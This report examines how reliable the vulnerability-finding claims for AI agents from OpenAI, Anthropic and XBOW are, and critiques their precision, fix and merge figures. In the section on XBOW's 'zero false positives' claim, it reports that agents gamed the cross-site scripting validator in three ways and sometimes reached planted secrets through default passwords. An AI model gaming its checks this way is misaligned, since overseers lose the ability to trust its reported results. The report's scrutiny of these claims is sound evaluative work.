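The 61 fixes are the best outside evidence for the result so far, although a maintainer can accept a fix without confirming that the flaw gives an attacker root access. The low share of flaws fixed is weak evidence about the others, because ten days is a short time to review hundreds of reports. Public discussion of a flaw is weaker evidence than a fix, because developers may be agreeing on a repair or arguing about whether there is a problem. Attackers can also read the discussion before users have a fix. Antipov's tally omits the number of reports that maintainers rejected, which is needed to estimate precision.

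Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes the maintainers as already "completely overwhelmed" by AI-assisted bug hunting. OpenAI's 948 flaws, from a single run, are nearly half the 2,000 in that title. The counts aren't equivalent, since a kernel CVE record need not involve a working attack, but the comparison gives an idea of the extra work.

A repair in the main code may also take time to reach users, who mostly run older released versions. Developers have to copy the repair into each supported version, a step called backporting, and sometimes they miss one, leaving a gap that attackers can look for. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi discusses his search for such gaps across software projects and how much easier they have become to find.

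Outsiders need a list of the flaws to check the total, but publishing details of several hundred unfixed flaws would help attackers. A full public check may therefore have to wait until most of the fixes are released. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* says the company expects its models to find more complicated bugs, which may take longer to fix. OpenAI reserves the right to publish details when it thinks this is in the public interest.

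### From Aardvark to Codex Security

The kernel run was a research project. OpenAI's product for ordinary code, Codex Security, grew out of Aardvark, an agent that OpenAI began testing with selected users in 2025. longform.social describes Aardvark as an agent that read code, tested possible attacks and reasoned about how someone might break in. OpenAI expanded Aardvark and renamed it Codex Security in March 2026. The agent first writes a threat model, a description of what an attacker might want from a program and where they could get in. It uses the threat model to search for flaws, then tries to validate them and suggests fixes.

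In 30 days of beta testing, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits, or recorded changes to source code. According to VPNCentral's *OpenAI says Codex Security scanned 1.2 million commits*, it reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. That is roughly one serious finding per 106 commits, which measures how often the agent reports a serious problem but not how often it is right. To allow readers to calculate its precision, OpenAI would have to publish how many of the 11,353 findings the code's owners confirmed.

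GReverse reports two improvements over the beta period, an 84% reduction in "alert noise" and a fall of more than 50% in false positives. Neither is a precision figure, and both are hard to interpret without a starting point. If the share of false findings halved from 80% to 40%, precision would triple from 20% to 60%, but developers would still have to discard two in every five findings. If it halved from 10% to 5%, precision would rise only from 90% to 95%.

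Public advisories offer a small check on this work. In August 2026, CIRCL's *Vulnerability Credits*, an index of who receives credit in security advisories, listed 59 credits for Codex Security. These are much better evidence than the beta totals because each comes from a published advisory. But they can't be used as a confirmation rate, because many of the beta findings were presumably in private code, which would have no public advisories, and several advisories can describe the same flaw.

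### Patch the Planet

In June OpenAI started Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits, in collaboration with HackerOne and Calif, to help maintainers of widely used open-source software. OpenAI says in *Patch the Planet* that security engineers review findings before maintainers see them, then help write patches and tests. SecurityWeek reports that the engineers also remove duplicates. OpenNET describes the kernel scan as part of the same initiative.

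According to PentesterLab, in one case GPT-5.5-Cyber built a fuzzing setup for zlib, a widely used compression library, on the grounds that rereading such heavily reviewed code was unlikely to turn up much. One test crashed the library. The model classified the crash as unlikely to matter in practice because it required an unrealistic error by the program using zlib. If that assessment was right, it saved the maintainers a report they would have had to reject.

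The first sprint covered 19 projects, including cURL and Python. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 37 patches that maintainers had merged into their code. By November the initiative's totals had reached 2,118 reports and 506 fixes, and maintainers had merged 69% of its patches.

The 69% merge rate is a good sign because maintainers outside OpenAI decided which patches to merge. But it covers only submitted patches, and the 506 fixes amount to about 24% of the 2,118 reports. If those 506 are the merged patches, the initiative had submitted about 730, so many reports had no separate patch. Some reports may have been too recent to have one, some may have shared a patch, and others may have been wrong. The totals alone don't show which explanation matters most.

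A merged patch doesn't necessarily repair a vulnerability, either. Trail of Bits says that the merges in its first sprint included new tests, automated security checks and features that maintainers had been meaning to add. These changes are useful and may prevent future flaws, but including them makes the merge rate a poor measure of how many vulnerability reports were correct.

Some maintainers were very happy with the results. One, quoted by Trail of Bits, says the team found nine new vulnerabilities in four days and that its reports were better than any others the project had received that year. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so they may not be typical. The comments suggest that careful human review can make AI-assisted reports welcome at projects that get many bad ones, but they can't show how good the agents' findings were before the engineers filtered them.

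OpenUK, an organization for open technology, calls AI vendors' vulnerability figures "largely self-reported and not directly comparable." Self-reporting is less of a problem for Patch the Planet's merged patches than for Codex Security's beta totals, because anyone can look up changes to open-source code. Patch the Planet is still difficult to compare with the kernel run, because its totals cover reports and patches that engineers have reviewed, while the kernel run's total covers working attacks. Some kernel reports may also appear in both totals.

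### The Defense Factory's rollback rate

OpenAI uses a similar process on its own systems. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes agents that continuously look for flaws, investigate them in isolated environments and prepare tested fixes for review. In a recent sprint, more than 250 people worked with the company's latest security models to find and repair flaws across OpenAI. The company reports that it later undid 0.53% of the fixes, or about one in 190.

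A low rollback rate suggests that the fixes rarely caused trouble. Engineers usually undo a change because it has broken something, such as a login page. They get no such warning when a fix leaves part of a vulnerability in place.

For example, the programmer of the web shop with the unsafe search box might block only the exact text from the agent's proof. Customers can still search, the shop's tests pass and the original attack fails, so nobody has a reason to undo the change, and it would count as a success in the rollback rate. But an attacker who writes the same command slightly differently can still read other people's orders. Lbath and colleagues therefore treat passing the tests and stopping the original attack as necessary for a correct patch, but not sufficient. They also find that repair is the least measured part of AI vulnerability research.

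If OpenAI's fixes had the 7% failure rate from the study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 70 in every 1,000 would be incomplete, but the company would roll back only about 5. That rate may not apply to OpenAI, whose agents can test repairs thoroughly, but the rollback figure doesn't rule it out. *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers are finding a growing share of security fixes to be incomplete or open to bypass. Such fixes can help attackers by showing them which code to examine.

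The rollback rate also depends on how long OpenAI watches each fix, since a recent one has had little time to cause problems. A better test would be to ask people who had not worked on the fixes to find another way to exploit the same flaw in a sample of the repaired systems.

OpenAI is fairly careful about its other repair figures, noting that a finding marked as completed in its records doesn't mean anyone has independently verified the repair. An outside firm, Cathedral, will take part in the next sprint. OpenAI announced in November that Cathedral's researchers would use OpenAI's models to challenge OpenAI's defenses. They may notice things that OpenAI's employees miss, especially if they can choose their own targets. But Cathedral is OpenAI's partner and will be using its models, so its work would be a stronger check if its researchers also tested the repairs by other means and published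 what they found.

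## Anthropic's scan of open-source software: a sample checked by outside firms

Anthropic has let outsiders check far more of its agents' findings than Cloudflare or OpenAI has. It hired six security research firms to examine flaws that Claude Mythos Preview reported in open-source software. By May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the findings the model rated most serious, and judged about nine in ten to be real. That is much better evidence of precision than a maker's own count, but Anthropic chose which findings the firms saw.

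Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public because it feared attackers would misuse it. About 50 organizations got access through a program called Project Glasswing. By their own counts, they found more than ten thousand high or critical vulnerabilities in their software within weeks, including 400 at Cloudflare. Outside firms checked findings from a separate project, in which Anthropic itself scanned open-source code.

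### How the agents searched

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler harness than Cloudflare's. Each agent works in an isolated environment with a program and its source code but no internet connection. Its instructions are essentially to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses what might be wrong, and runs the program to test the guess. It then either reports that it found nothing or writes a bug report with a proof and the steps to reproduce the flaw.

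The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A list of constants would get a 1, while code that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. Many agents then work at once, starting with the highest-rated files. Each agent starts from a different file so that they don't all find the same bug.

At the end, another Mythos Preview agent has to confirm that each report is "real and interesting," mainly to remove bugs that exist but would hardly ever matter. Cloudflare instead tells its second agent to refute a finding. Asking an agent to confirm one may well produce more agreement, so the hunting agent's earlier run of the program is probably the better check on whether a bug exists.

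That check works best for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't touch. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects these errors while a program runs, and Carlini and colleagues say it separates real bugs from invented ones perfectly. When they sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all 112 were real. Logic errors, such as a login page that accepts users without a password, have no equivalent tool because the program does nothing that a tool could detect as a violation. The precision of such a scan therefore depends partly on what share of its findings are memory errors.

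Carlini and colleagues report running the harness about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

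### From 23,019 candidates to a projected 3,900

By May 22, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its *Project Glasswing* update from that day gives these counts:

| Stage | Count | Who made the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | Mythos Preview |
| Rated high or critical | 6,202 | Mythos Preview |
| Of those, assessed by reviewers | 1,752 | Six outside firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic |
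| Real | 1,587 (90.6%) | The same reviewers |
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) | The same reviewers |

Both percentages are shares of the 1,752. They differ because 493 flaws were real but reviewers rated them less serious than the model had.

Anthropic projects from these figures that the scan has already found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. The calculation is 6,202 × 1,094 / 1,752, or about 3,870. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of these, so roughly 2,780 more would have to be among the 4,450 they had not yet assessed.

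If the 1,752 were a random sample of the 6,202, the projection would be very precise, with a margin of error of only about 120 either way. Without a random sample, the confirmation rate in the rest could be quite different, and the total would change a lot:

| Share of the remaining 4,450 confirmed as high or critical | Projected total |
|---|---|
| 62.4%, as in the assessed group | about 3,870 |
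| 50% | about 3,320 |
| 40% | about 2,870 |
| 30% | about 2,430 |

### How reviewers got their sample

Anthropic does not say it chose the sample at random, and according to Carlini and colleagues, it sends the highest-severity bugs to human reviewers. The 1,752 findings therefore probably include a larger share rated critical than the 4,450 do.

Checking the critical findings first could bias the projection in either direction. A finding that the model rated critical can drop one level and still count as high, while one rated high cannot, so the projection could be too large. But it could be too small if the model's critical ratings are the most inflated.

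The order in which the firms checked findings could also have skewed the sample. If they began with findings that were easy to reproduce, they would have seen many memory errors and left more of the doubtful logic errors for later. Anthropic could test this by giving the firms a random sample of 300 of the remaining findings, which would be enough to estimate the confirmation rate to within about six percentage points.

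Later reviews partly check the precision reported in May. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that by May the firms had reviewed 1,900 findings of all severities, and 1,726 (90.8%) were real. By November 2, the public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains showed totals of 6,376 reviewed and 6,009 real (94.2%). About 96% of the roughly 4,480 findings reviewed in between were real, which is good evidence that the precision reported in May was not a fluke of the first batch.

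The November figure includes findings from newer models, and it counts a bug as real even if someone had already reported it or the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix it. It also doesn't test the projection of 3,900, which depends on how severe the flaws are as well as whether they exist.

The 90.6% doesn't apply to the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low in May. Reviewers appear to have looked at only about 150 of those (1,900 minus 1,752). The firms checked the model's reports but did not search the same code themselves, so the share of flaws the model missed is unknown.

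### How serious the flaws are

In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. In Anthropic's larger May sample, however, about 31% of the real flaws that the model had rated high or critical turned out to be medium or low.

The November dashboard again shows a high rate of agreement, 88% across 1,868 findings. Of the findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms put 96% in one of those two categories. But this comparison includes only findings that Anthropic has reported to maintainers or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes the serious ones. Many findings that the firms downgraded may therefore be missing, so the May figures are a better guide to how often Claude's severity ratings are too high.

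Maintainers give even lower ratings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers know how people use their software, but some may play down flaws in their own work.

### From reports to repairs

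By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14%). Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. It gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many already had more reports than they could handle. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

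Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the dashboard as then listing 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 patches, counting flaws of every severity. Help Net Security mistakenly gives 281 as the number of projects scanned. At the maintainers' request, Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the reports (71%) without a human check. In April, Carlini and colleagues had said contractors were validating every report before it went out.

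By November the totals had grown to 5,087 reports in 680 projects, with 629 known patches. The age of the reports no longer explains why so few have led to a fix, since the 1,596 sent by May 22 had all passed the 90-day mark by the end of August. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, about 60% of the early reports would still have no known patch. That share could be somewhat lower if Anthropic later removed some of them as duplicates.

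Lbath and colleagues divide the November reports by whether a firm had reviewed them first:

| How the report reached maintainers | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Directly from Anthropic | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Reviewed reports were about five times as likely as direct reports to lead to a fix. Direct reports may be more recent or describe less serious flaws, and maintainers may reasonably start with reports that somebody has already checked, so the 95% of direct reports that have not led to a fix cannot be assumed to be false. Anthropic does warn that the direct reports may contain false positives, and it has published no precision figure for them.

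Reporting is a bottleneck too. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had reported fewer than 1,900 of them to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that maintainers would not fix, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. In August, according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic set aside $35 million in Claude credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their projects.

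Anthropic also had to correct its own count. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total number of reports was lower in November than in October because many reported findings duplicated the company's other findings.

### Evidence from wolfSSL and Mozilla

Some findings are now public, so outsiders can examine them. The clearest case is CVE-2026-5194, a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The library accepted some digital signatures without properly checking them. According to Anthropic, an attacker could have forged a certificate to make a fake bank website look genuine.

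MITRE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), the official record, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and credits Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic. So do the release notes for the repaired version, which Openwall (2026) reproduces. Claude and the maintainer both rate the flaw critical in Anthropic's public entry for the finding, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*.

The CVE record names a person rather than a model, but wolfSSL confirms in its own post that Mythos Preview found the flaw. The company says the scan led to eight CVE records and a new release. It also says it already spends thousands of dollars a month testing its code with Opus and other models, none of which had found these flaws. This is strong evidence because it comes from the software's owner. According to Lbath and colleagues, 97% of the reports at wolfSSL were confirmed.

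However, Anthropic chose to feature wolfSSL, so the project's experience may be better than average. At curl, a widely used program for transferring data, only one of five findings proved to be a vulnerability.

Anthropic also reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. A fix by the software's owner is better evidence that a vulnerability is real than a verdict from a firm that Anthropic pays. But the count excludes any false findings that Mozilla's engineers had to discard, so it can't establish the model's precision.

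flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), a report by a critical security blog, argues that only about three of the 271 match Mozilla's published advisories. Both counts could be correct, because a software maker can group many memory bugs under one CVE number. A reader who wants to check the 271 would have to look at the individual code changes.

A single finding can also receive two CVE numbers, as Anthropic's dashboard shows for one finding in wolfSSL and one in the operating system FreeBSD. By November, Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVE numbers, but fewer than 100 of the corresponding records were public.

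### What a published hash proves

Anthropic publishes cryptographic hashes of its reports on flaws that are still secret, and can publish the reports themselves after the flaws are fixed. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing even one letter produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same hash. Once a report is out, anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the one Anthropic published earlier.

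A match proves that Anthropic had that exact report when it published the hash. The report includes the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it and any severity ratings available at the time, so Anthropic can't have changed these details afterward or copied them from someone who found the flaw later.

But a match doesn't prove that the flaw is real, since a false report has a hash too. It also doesn't prove that a model found the flaw without human help. The "date committed" on Anthropic's list comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or published the hash, so an outsider who wants to know who found a flaw first would need an archived copy of the list.

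Anthropic also never removes a hash from the list. If it withdraws a finding, the entry stays and is marked as withdrawn, which makes failures harder to hide. However, an entry withdrawn before publication shows only a hash and a date, so outsiders can't tell whether the finding was false or a duplicate. The list also had only 7,349 entries in November, compared with 37,966 candidates.

### The dispute over withheld data

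The flyingpenguin report advised companies in June not to base decisions on Anthropic's claims until someone had verified them independently. It objected that Anthropic had published no steps for reproducing the attacks, and that the 90.6% figure covered only about 8% of the model's findings. It also noted that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public and expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations before anyone had done so. Anthropic therefore had a financial interest in claims that few people could check.

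The report unfairly compares 75 fixes with 23,019 candidates. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, and the 75 fixes were all for flaws among the 530 high or critical ones that Anthropic had reported.

Anthropic replies that publishing the details would endanger people who use the software. It waits the usual 90 days before disclosing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if maintainers release one within that time. In April more than 99% of the flaws had no patch, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Anthropic kept its promise to report publicly within 90 days of the launch, but its May update consisted mostly of totals and a few examples.

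This is a good reason to withhold the details of unfixed flaws, but not to leave out how Anthropic chose the 1,752 findings or how precision differed between memory errors and logic errors, since that information would not help an attacker.

The reply also depends on Anthropic publishing details once its own deadlines pass, which it was slow to do at first. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found in June that ten findings were past the 90-day limit. The list of hashes included only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had announced 88 advisories. When Garrity checked again about five months into the project, the dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but the list included only 202.

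By then Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 findings and marked two as duplicates, more than the list showed as fixed. Garrity says this makes him question the company's precision figure of 91.4%. The discrepancies are a good reason to be wary of Anthropic's bookkeeping, but they are weaker evidence about precision, because Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn if the finding was false, if someone already knew about the flaw, or if an edit to the report gave it a new hash.

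### Attempts to reproduce the findings with other models

Several groups have tried to find the same flaws with cheaper models. Most of the attempts that flyingpenguin lists target two flaws that Anthropic showcased, the old one in OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD. The security company AISLE reported that all eight open-weight models it tested, which anyone can download, detected the FreeBSD flaw. Another company, Vidoc, found it with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

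The value of these results depends on whether AISLE and Vidoc told their models where to look, and flyingpenguin doesn't say whether either did. Finding a flaw in an operating system means searching thousands of files, almost all of them free of it. A tester who gives the model only the faulty function has already done most of that search. A model that called every function vulnerable would pass such a test every time. A fair test would include many sound functions and count the false alarms, or give the model the whole program without hints.

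Two other attempts used a harness to search for the flaws. A researcher called clearbluejar recovered the FreeBSD flaw with two open-weight models on a single consumer graphics card, and attributed the result mainly to the harness. Niels Provos, who had added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, found that flaw again with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. Anyone repeating a published discovery knows at least which program to search, but Provos's harness also found new flaws.

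It is also unclear how new the FreeBSD flaw was. According to flyingpenguin, MIT fixed the same error in its own copy of the code in 2007, and Mythos Preview's training data would have included that fix. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model can't have memorized a flaw that nobody knew about. If flyingpenguin is right, that argument fails for this example, since the model could have recognized a known mistake. Finding the flaw was useful either way, because FreeBSD still contained it.

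More recent work shows that open-weight models can find new flaws with high precision. Lbath and colleagues cite a result from Galea Curmi and Wilde, who found that 94.5% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's reports on a program in commercial use were true. This doesn't mean the model would have found everything Mythos Preview did. Other models had already examined wolfSSL's code and missed the flaws, although they may have had less computing time or a worse harness.

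Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in turning flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI, a research group, treats this as a separate skill from finding flaws and considers the model a major advance in it. In a test by Carlini and colleagues on known Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. An outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but only with human guidance. The advantage didn't last long. In a comparison that Anthropic ran, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released in August, built complete attacks on browser flaws in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

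## XBOW on HackerOne: reports judged by the companies that received them

XBOW, a startup that sells autonomous penetration tests, tried its agent on HackerOne, one of the best-known bug bounty platforms. On these platforms, the company whose software contains the supposed flaw judges the report, and it may have to pay if the flaw is real. Anthropic, by contrast, paid the firms that checked its findings and decided which findings they saw. XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by June 2025, according to its *The Road to Top 1*. Lbath and colleagues count 72% of the 886 reports with a verdict as genuine. The same verdicts can give a success rate anywhere from 15% to 96%, depending on which of them count as a success.

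### How a bounty platform judges a report

A company on HackerOne publishes a policy listing which of its systems outsiders may test and which kinds of flaw it wants reported. Some companies run bug bounty programs, which pay for valid reports, and others run vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs), which accept reports without paying.

The company isn't always the first to judge. In programs that HackerOne manages, HackerOne's own analysts validate each report, according to HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*. They take out duplicates and reports that need no action, then pass the valid ones to the company. HackerOne's *Report States* defines the possible verdicts, and HackerOne's *Reputation* lists the points that each one earns or costs the sender:

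| Verdict | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Triaged | The flaw is valid and the company should fix it | +7 |
| Resolved | The company has dealt with the flaw | +7 in total |
| Duplicate | The company already knew, or one fix covers several reports | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the earlier report |
| Informative | The information is valid but needs no action | 0 |
| Not applicable | The report shows no valid, reproducible flaw | −5 |

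"Triaged" here means that the report has passed triage, but HackerOne still treats it as open because the flaw is presumably still there. An informative report may also describe a real flaw. For example, if the web shop uses another company's payment page and its policy excludes other companies' software, the shop can mark a real flaw in that page as informative.

Companies have good reason to judge reports carefully, since accepting a false one wastes their engineers' time and sometimes a bounty. But they can see who sent each report, and *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of invalid bug bounty reports, finds that reporters with higher reputations tend to get better verdicts in borderline cases. XBOW's borderline reports may have benefited in this way as it rose in the rankings.

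Some companies that receive reports now use agents to judge them. Elastic, a software company, received more than 1,390 reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2026. It built a triage system in which every conclusion goes through a separate adversarial review, and tested it on 764 reports with known outcomes. The system's verdicts matched those of Elastic's engineers 85% of the time. At that rate, its verdicts would differ from roughly 130 of the 886 that people gave XBOW's reports.

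### Evidence that ordinary code can check

XBOW tries to remove false findings before anyone outside the company sees them. Dolan-Gavitt reported at Black Hat that when XBOW's researchers simply asked a model whether a flaw was real, it approved a very high share of false ones. XBOW therefore requires its agents to produce evidence and checks it with validators, which are programs that contain no AI.

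The most reliable evidence is a planted secret. To test the web shop, a script generates a long random string and stores it in a part of the database that visitors should never see. The agent isn't given the string and has to obtain it. If it finds a way to read the database through the search box, it submits what it found, and ordinary code compares it with the original. A match is very strong evidence that protected data got out, because nobody could guess the string and the check doesn't rely on the agent's account of the attack.

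A match doesn't show how the agent got the secret, though. In XBOW's tests of open-source software, agents often got it by logging in as the administrator with the default password, until XBOW's staff changed that password. Reaching the secret this way reveals a problem with the testers' setup, but doesn't show that the program's code has a flaw.

The secret can also go in a file on the server, or on an internal website that only the server can reach. All these versions need the owner's cooperation, and XBOW couldn't plant secrets in the systems of companies on HackerOne, so it had to use checks that work from outside. For cross-site scripting, a program opens the page in an automated browser and looks for a sign that the attacker's script ran on the right site. For database injection, the agent supplies two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and another that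 should make it pause for five. Ordinary code then sends both and times the replies.

Dolan-Gavitt classes the outside checks for database injection, file reading and running commands as heuristic, with "somewhat higher" false positives. For example, a website that happens to slow down during a test could look as if the attack had caused the delay. To prove that an attacker can read files on a server, XBOW can ask for one well-known file or, more strictly, for a short program that fetches any file by name. The stricter check lets in fewer false findings but will miss some real flaws, presumably including those that expose only a single folder.

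Breaches of business rules are harder to prove. If testers put a secret in one customer's private profile, an agent logged in as another customer can prove it read the profile by returning the secret. XBOW found a flaw in Redmine, a project-management program, by planting secrets by hand in this way. But someone first has to work out which data should be private. The method also works only for flaws that reveal information, so it would not detect one that lets a customer cancel a stranger's order, because there is no secret to return.

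Muñoz (2026), in *Getting to “Should I?”, Instead of “Can I?”*, explains how XBOW now judges possible violations of access rules. The same reply from a website can be correct in one application and a serious flaw in another, and Muñoz once spent about an hour deciding one case. XBOW first had a model list arguments for and against each finding and then decide. This worked better than expected, but the model lacked information about how the application was supposed to behave. XBOW then added agents that log in as a manager or an ordinary user, browse normally and record what each role can do. Muñoz reports that false positives fell significantly but gives no rate. XBOW relies on a model's judgment for these flaws, much as Cloudflare does.

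### Testing "zero false positives"

Dolan-Gavitt's talk had "zero false positives" in its title but gave several reasons to doubt that claim. Agents cheated XBOW's check for cross-site scripting in three ways. In the first, the check didn't look at what kind of address the agent had submitted, so the agent submitted one that itself contained the script, which ran even though the website had no flaw. In the second, the agent took advantage of XBOW having accidentally turned off a browser protection that keeps sites apart. In the third, the agent exploited a rule that accepted a message in the browser's log as proof. XBOW noticed these cases, but it would count a similar cheat as a confirmed flaw if nobody noticed it.

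The talk's main results don't measure the false-positive rate either. XBOW selected web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software with about 25 million entries, and attacked each one 100 times for each type of flaw. It reported 174 vulnerabilities to maintainers. By August 2025, 22 had CVE numbers, and someone still had to find the maintainers for about 650 more issues and report them. Dolan-Gavitt didn't say how many of the 174 the maintainers had confirmed or rejected.

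CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* reports a more modest claim from XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, that the false-positive rate is between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. That is a very good rate, and a later test paid for by a competitor, Aikido, put XBOW's at 3%. A claim of zero false positives is fair only for findings that a planted secret proves, and only if the secret's location, the setup and the checking code are all sound.

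XBOW still writes that "deterministic logic decides what's real" (Ziegler, 2026, *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*). Deterministic logic here means code that always gives the same answer to the same evidence. But XBOW had acknowledged in June 2025 that some of its validators use a language model, and Muñoz wrote almost three months after Ziegler that deterministic logic can't settle questions of access.

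### The verdicts of June 2025

XBOW's breakdown lists 130 reports as resolved, 303 as triaged, 208 as duplicates, 209 as informative and 36 as not applicable. Another 33 were new and 125 were awaiting review. These add up to 1,044, so the breakdown leaves out about 16 of the roughly 1,060 reports. Lbath and colleagues describe the 886 reports in the first five groups as closed, although the 303 triaged reports were still open. They count the resolved, triaged and duplicate reports as genuine, which gives 72% of the 886.

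| Reports counted as successes | Out of | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved, triaged and duplicate | 886 with a verdict | 72% |
| Resolved and triaged | 678 with a verdict other than duplicate | 64% |
| Resolved and triaged | 886 with a verdict | 49% |
| Resolved only | 886 with a verdict | 15% |
| All except not applicable | 886 with a verdict | 96% |
| Resolved, triaged and duplicate | All 1,044 | 61% |
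| The same, plus every undecided report | All 1,044 | 77% |

The 64% and 72% figures are the best guides to how often the agent finds a flaw that a company acknowledges. The 72% figure assumes that every duplicate was genuine. Most probably were, but HackerOne also labels a report a duplicate when the earlier report turned out to be wrong. The 64% figure leaves duplicates out, which is the same as assuming that they were genuine as often as the other reports. The 49% figure is the best guide to how often a company will learn something new from a report.

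The 96% figure includes informative reports, counting them as real flaws that the company didn't want to fix. XBOW says that many of these reports came from programs whose policies excluded the type of flaw or the software involved, which is plausible, but it doesn't say how many. The figure does imply that at most 4% of the verdicts were outright rejections, which fits de Moor's range. The agent may therefore have been much better at judging whether a flaw existed than whether the company would want to fix it.

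The 130 fixes understate the agent's success, because many companies had had little time to fix the problems. Most of the 303 triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programs, which, according to XBOW, acknowledged the issue but did not resolve it. Accepting a report requires little of such a program, so its acceptance is weaker evidence than a bounty.

XBOW also writes that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners," but its own breakdown shows that companies had marked 245 reports as informative or not applicable and had not yet decided on 158 others. XBOW says that program owners rated 54 submissions from the previous 90 days as critical, 242 as high, 524 as medium and 65 as low. That makes 885 ratings, but only 641 reports in the whole record were resolved, triaged or duplicates, so at least 244 of the ratings must belong to reports that no company had accepted. The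 296 high and critical ratings are therefore not a count of confirmed serious flaws.

### What people did before a report went out

XBOW's staff decided where to point its agent, although the company describes the agent as needing no human input. HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of possible targets. XBOW built a system that scored them by features such as login forms, protective software and the number of pages an attacker could reach. The system also grouped near-identical sites so that the agent wouldn't attack the same flaw repeatedly. Language models and XBOW's staff read the companies' policies and made some mistakes. One program removed XBOW under its ban on automatic scanners. Because XBOW selected promising targets, its success rate may not apply to a typical company on HackerOne.

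XBOW's security team also reviewed every finding before submitting it, as HackerOne required for automated tools. Ziegler says the review was for compliance and the reviewers took no part in finding or exploiting flaws. But a reviewer who recognized a false finding is unlikely to have submitted it. XBOW has not said how many findings the team held back. If the team discarded 300 false ones, for example, the agent's own success rate would be 641 out of 1,186, or 54%, instead of 72%. Lbath and colleagues mention the review in an appendix.

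The team apparently also withdrew some reports after sending them. XBOW says its own staff closed most of the 36 reports marked not applicable. Under HackerOne's current rules, a sender loses no points for withdrawing such a report but loses five if the company rejects it.

### What the leaderboard ranked

In June 2025, XBOW announced that its agent had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins confirms this in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* and specifies that the ranking was by reputation. In August, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the agent had placed first on the global leaderboard for the second quarter, and said that XBOW would stop trying to climb the rankings. In March 2026, Ziegler described the result as "#1 on the global leaderboard," without mentioning that the ranking covered three months.

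On HackerOne, a researcher who reports many minor flaws can outrank one who finds a few severe ones in reputation. A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points to those given for the verdict, depending on how it compares with the program's average. Under the current rules, four accepted reports with the smallest bounties earn 68 points, while one with the largest earns 57.

CyberScoop reports a score of about 17 for XBOW, which Prins interprets as a sign that it focuses on low- and medium-severity flaws. The article calls this a reputation score, but 17 points would be too low to lead any ranking. The figure is presumably what HackerOne's *signal and impact* calls Impact, the average reputation gained per bounty, on a scale from 0 to 50. An average of 17 means XBOW's typical bounty was near or a little below what the program usually paid. The score excludes reports to unpaid programs, which made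 up much of XBOW's record.

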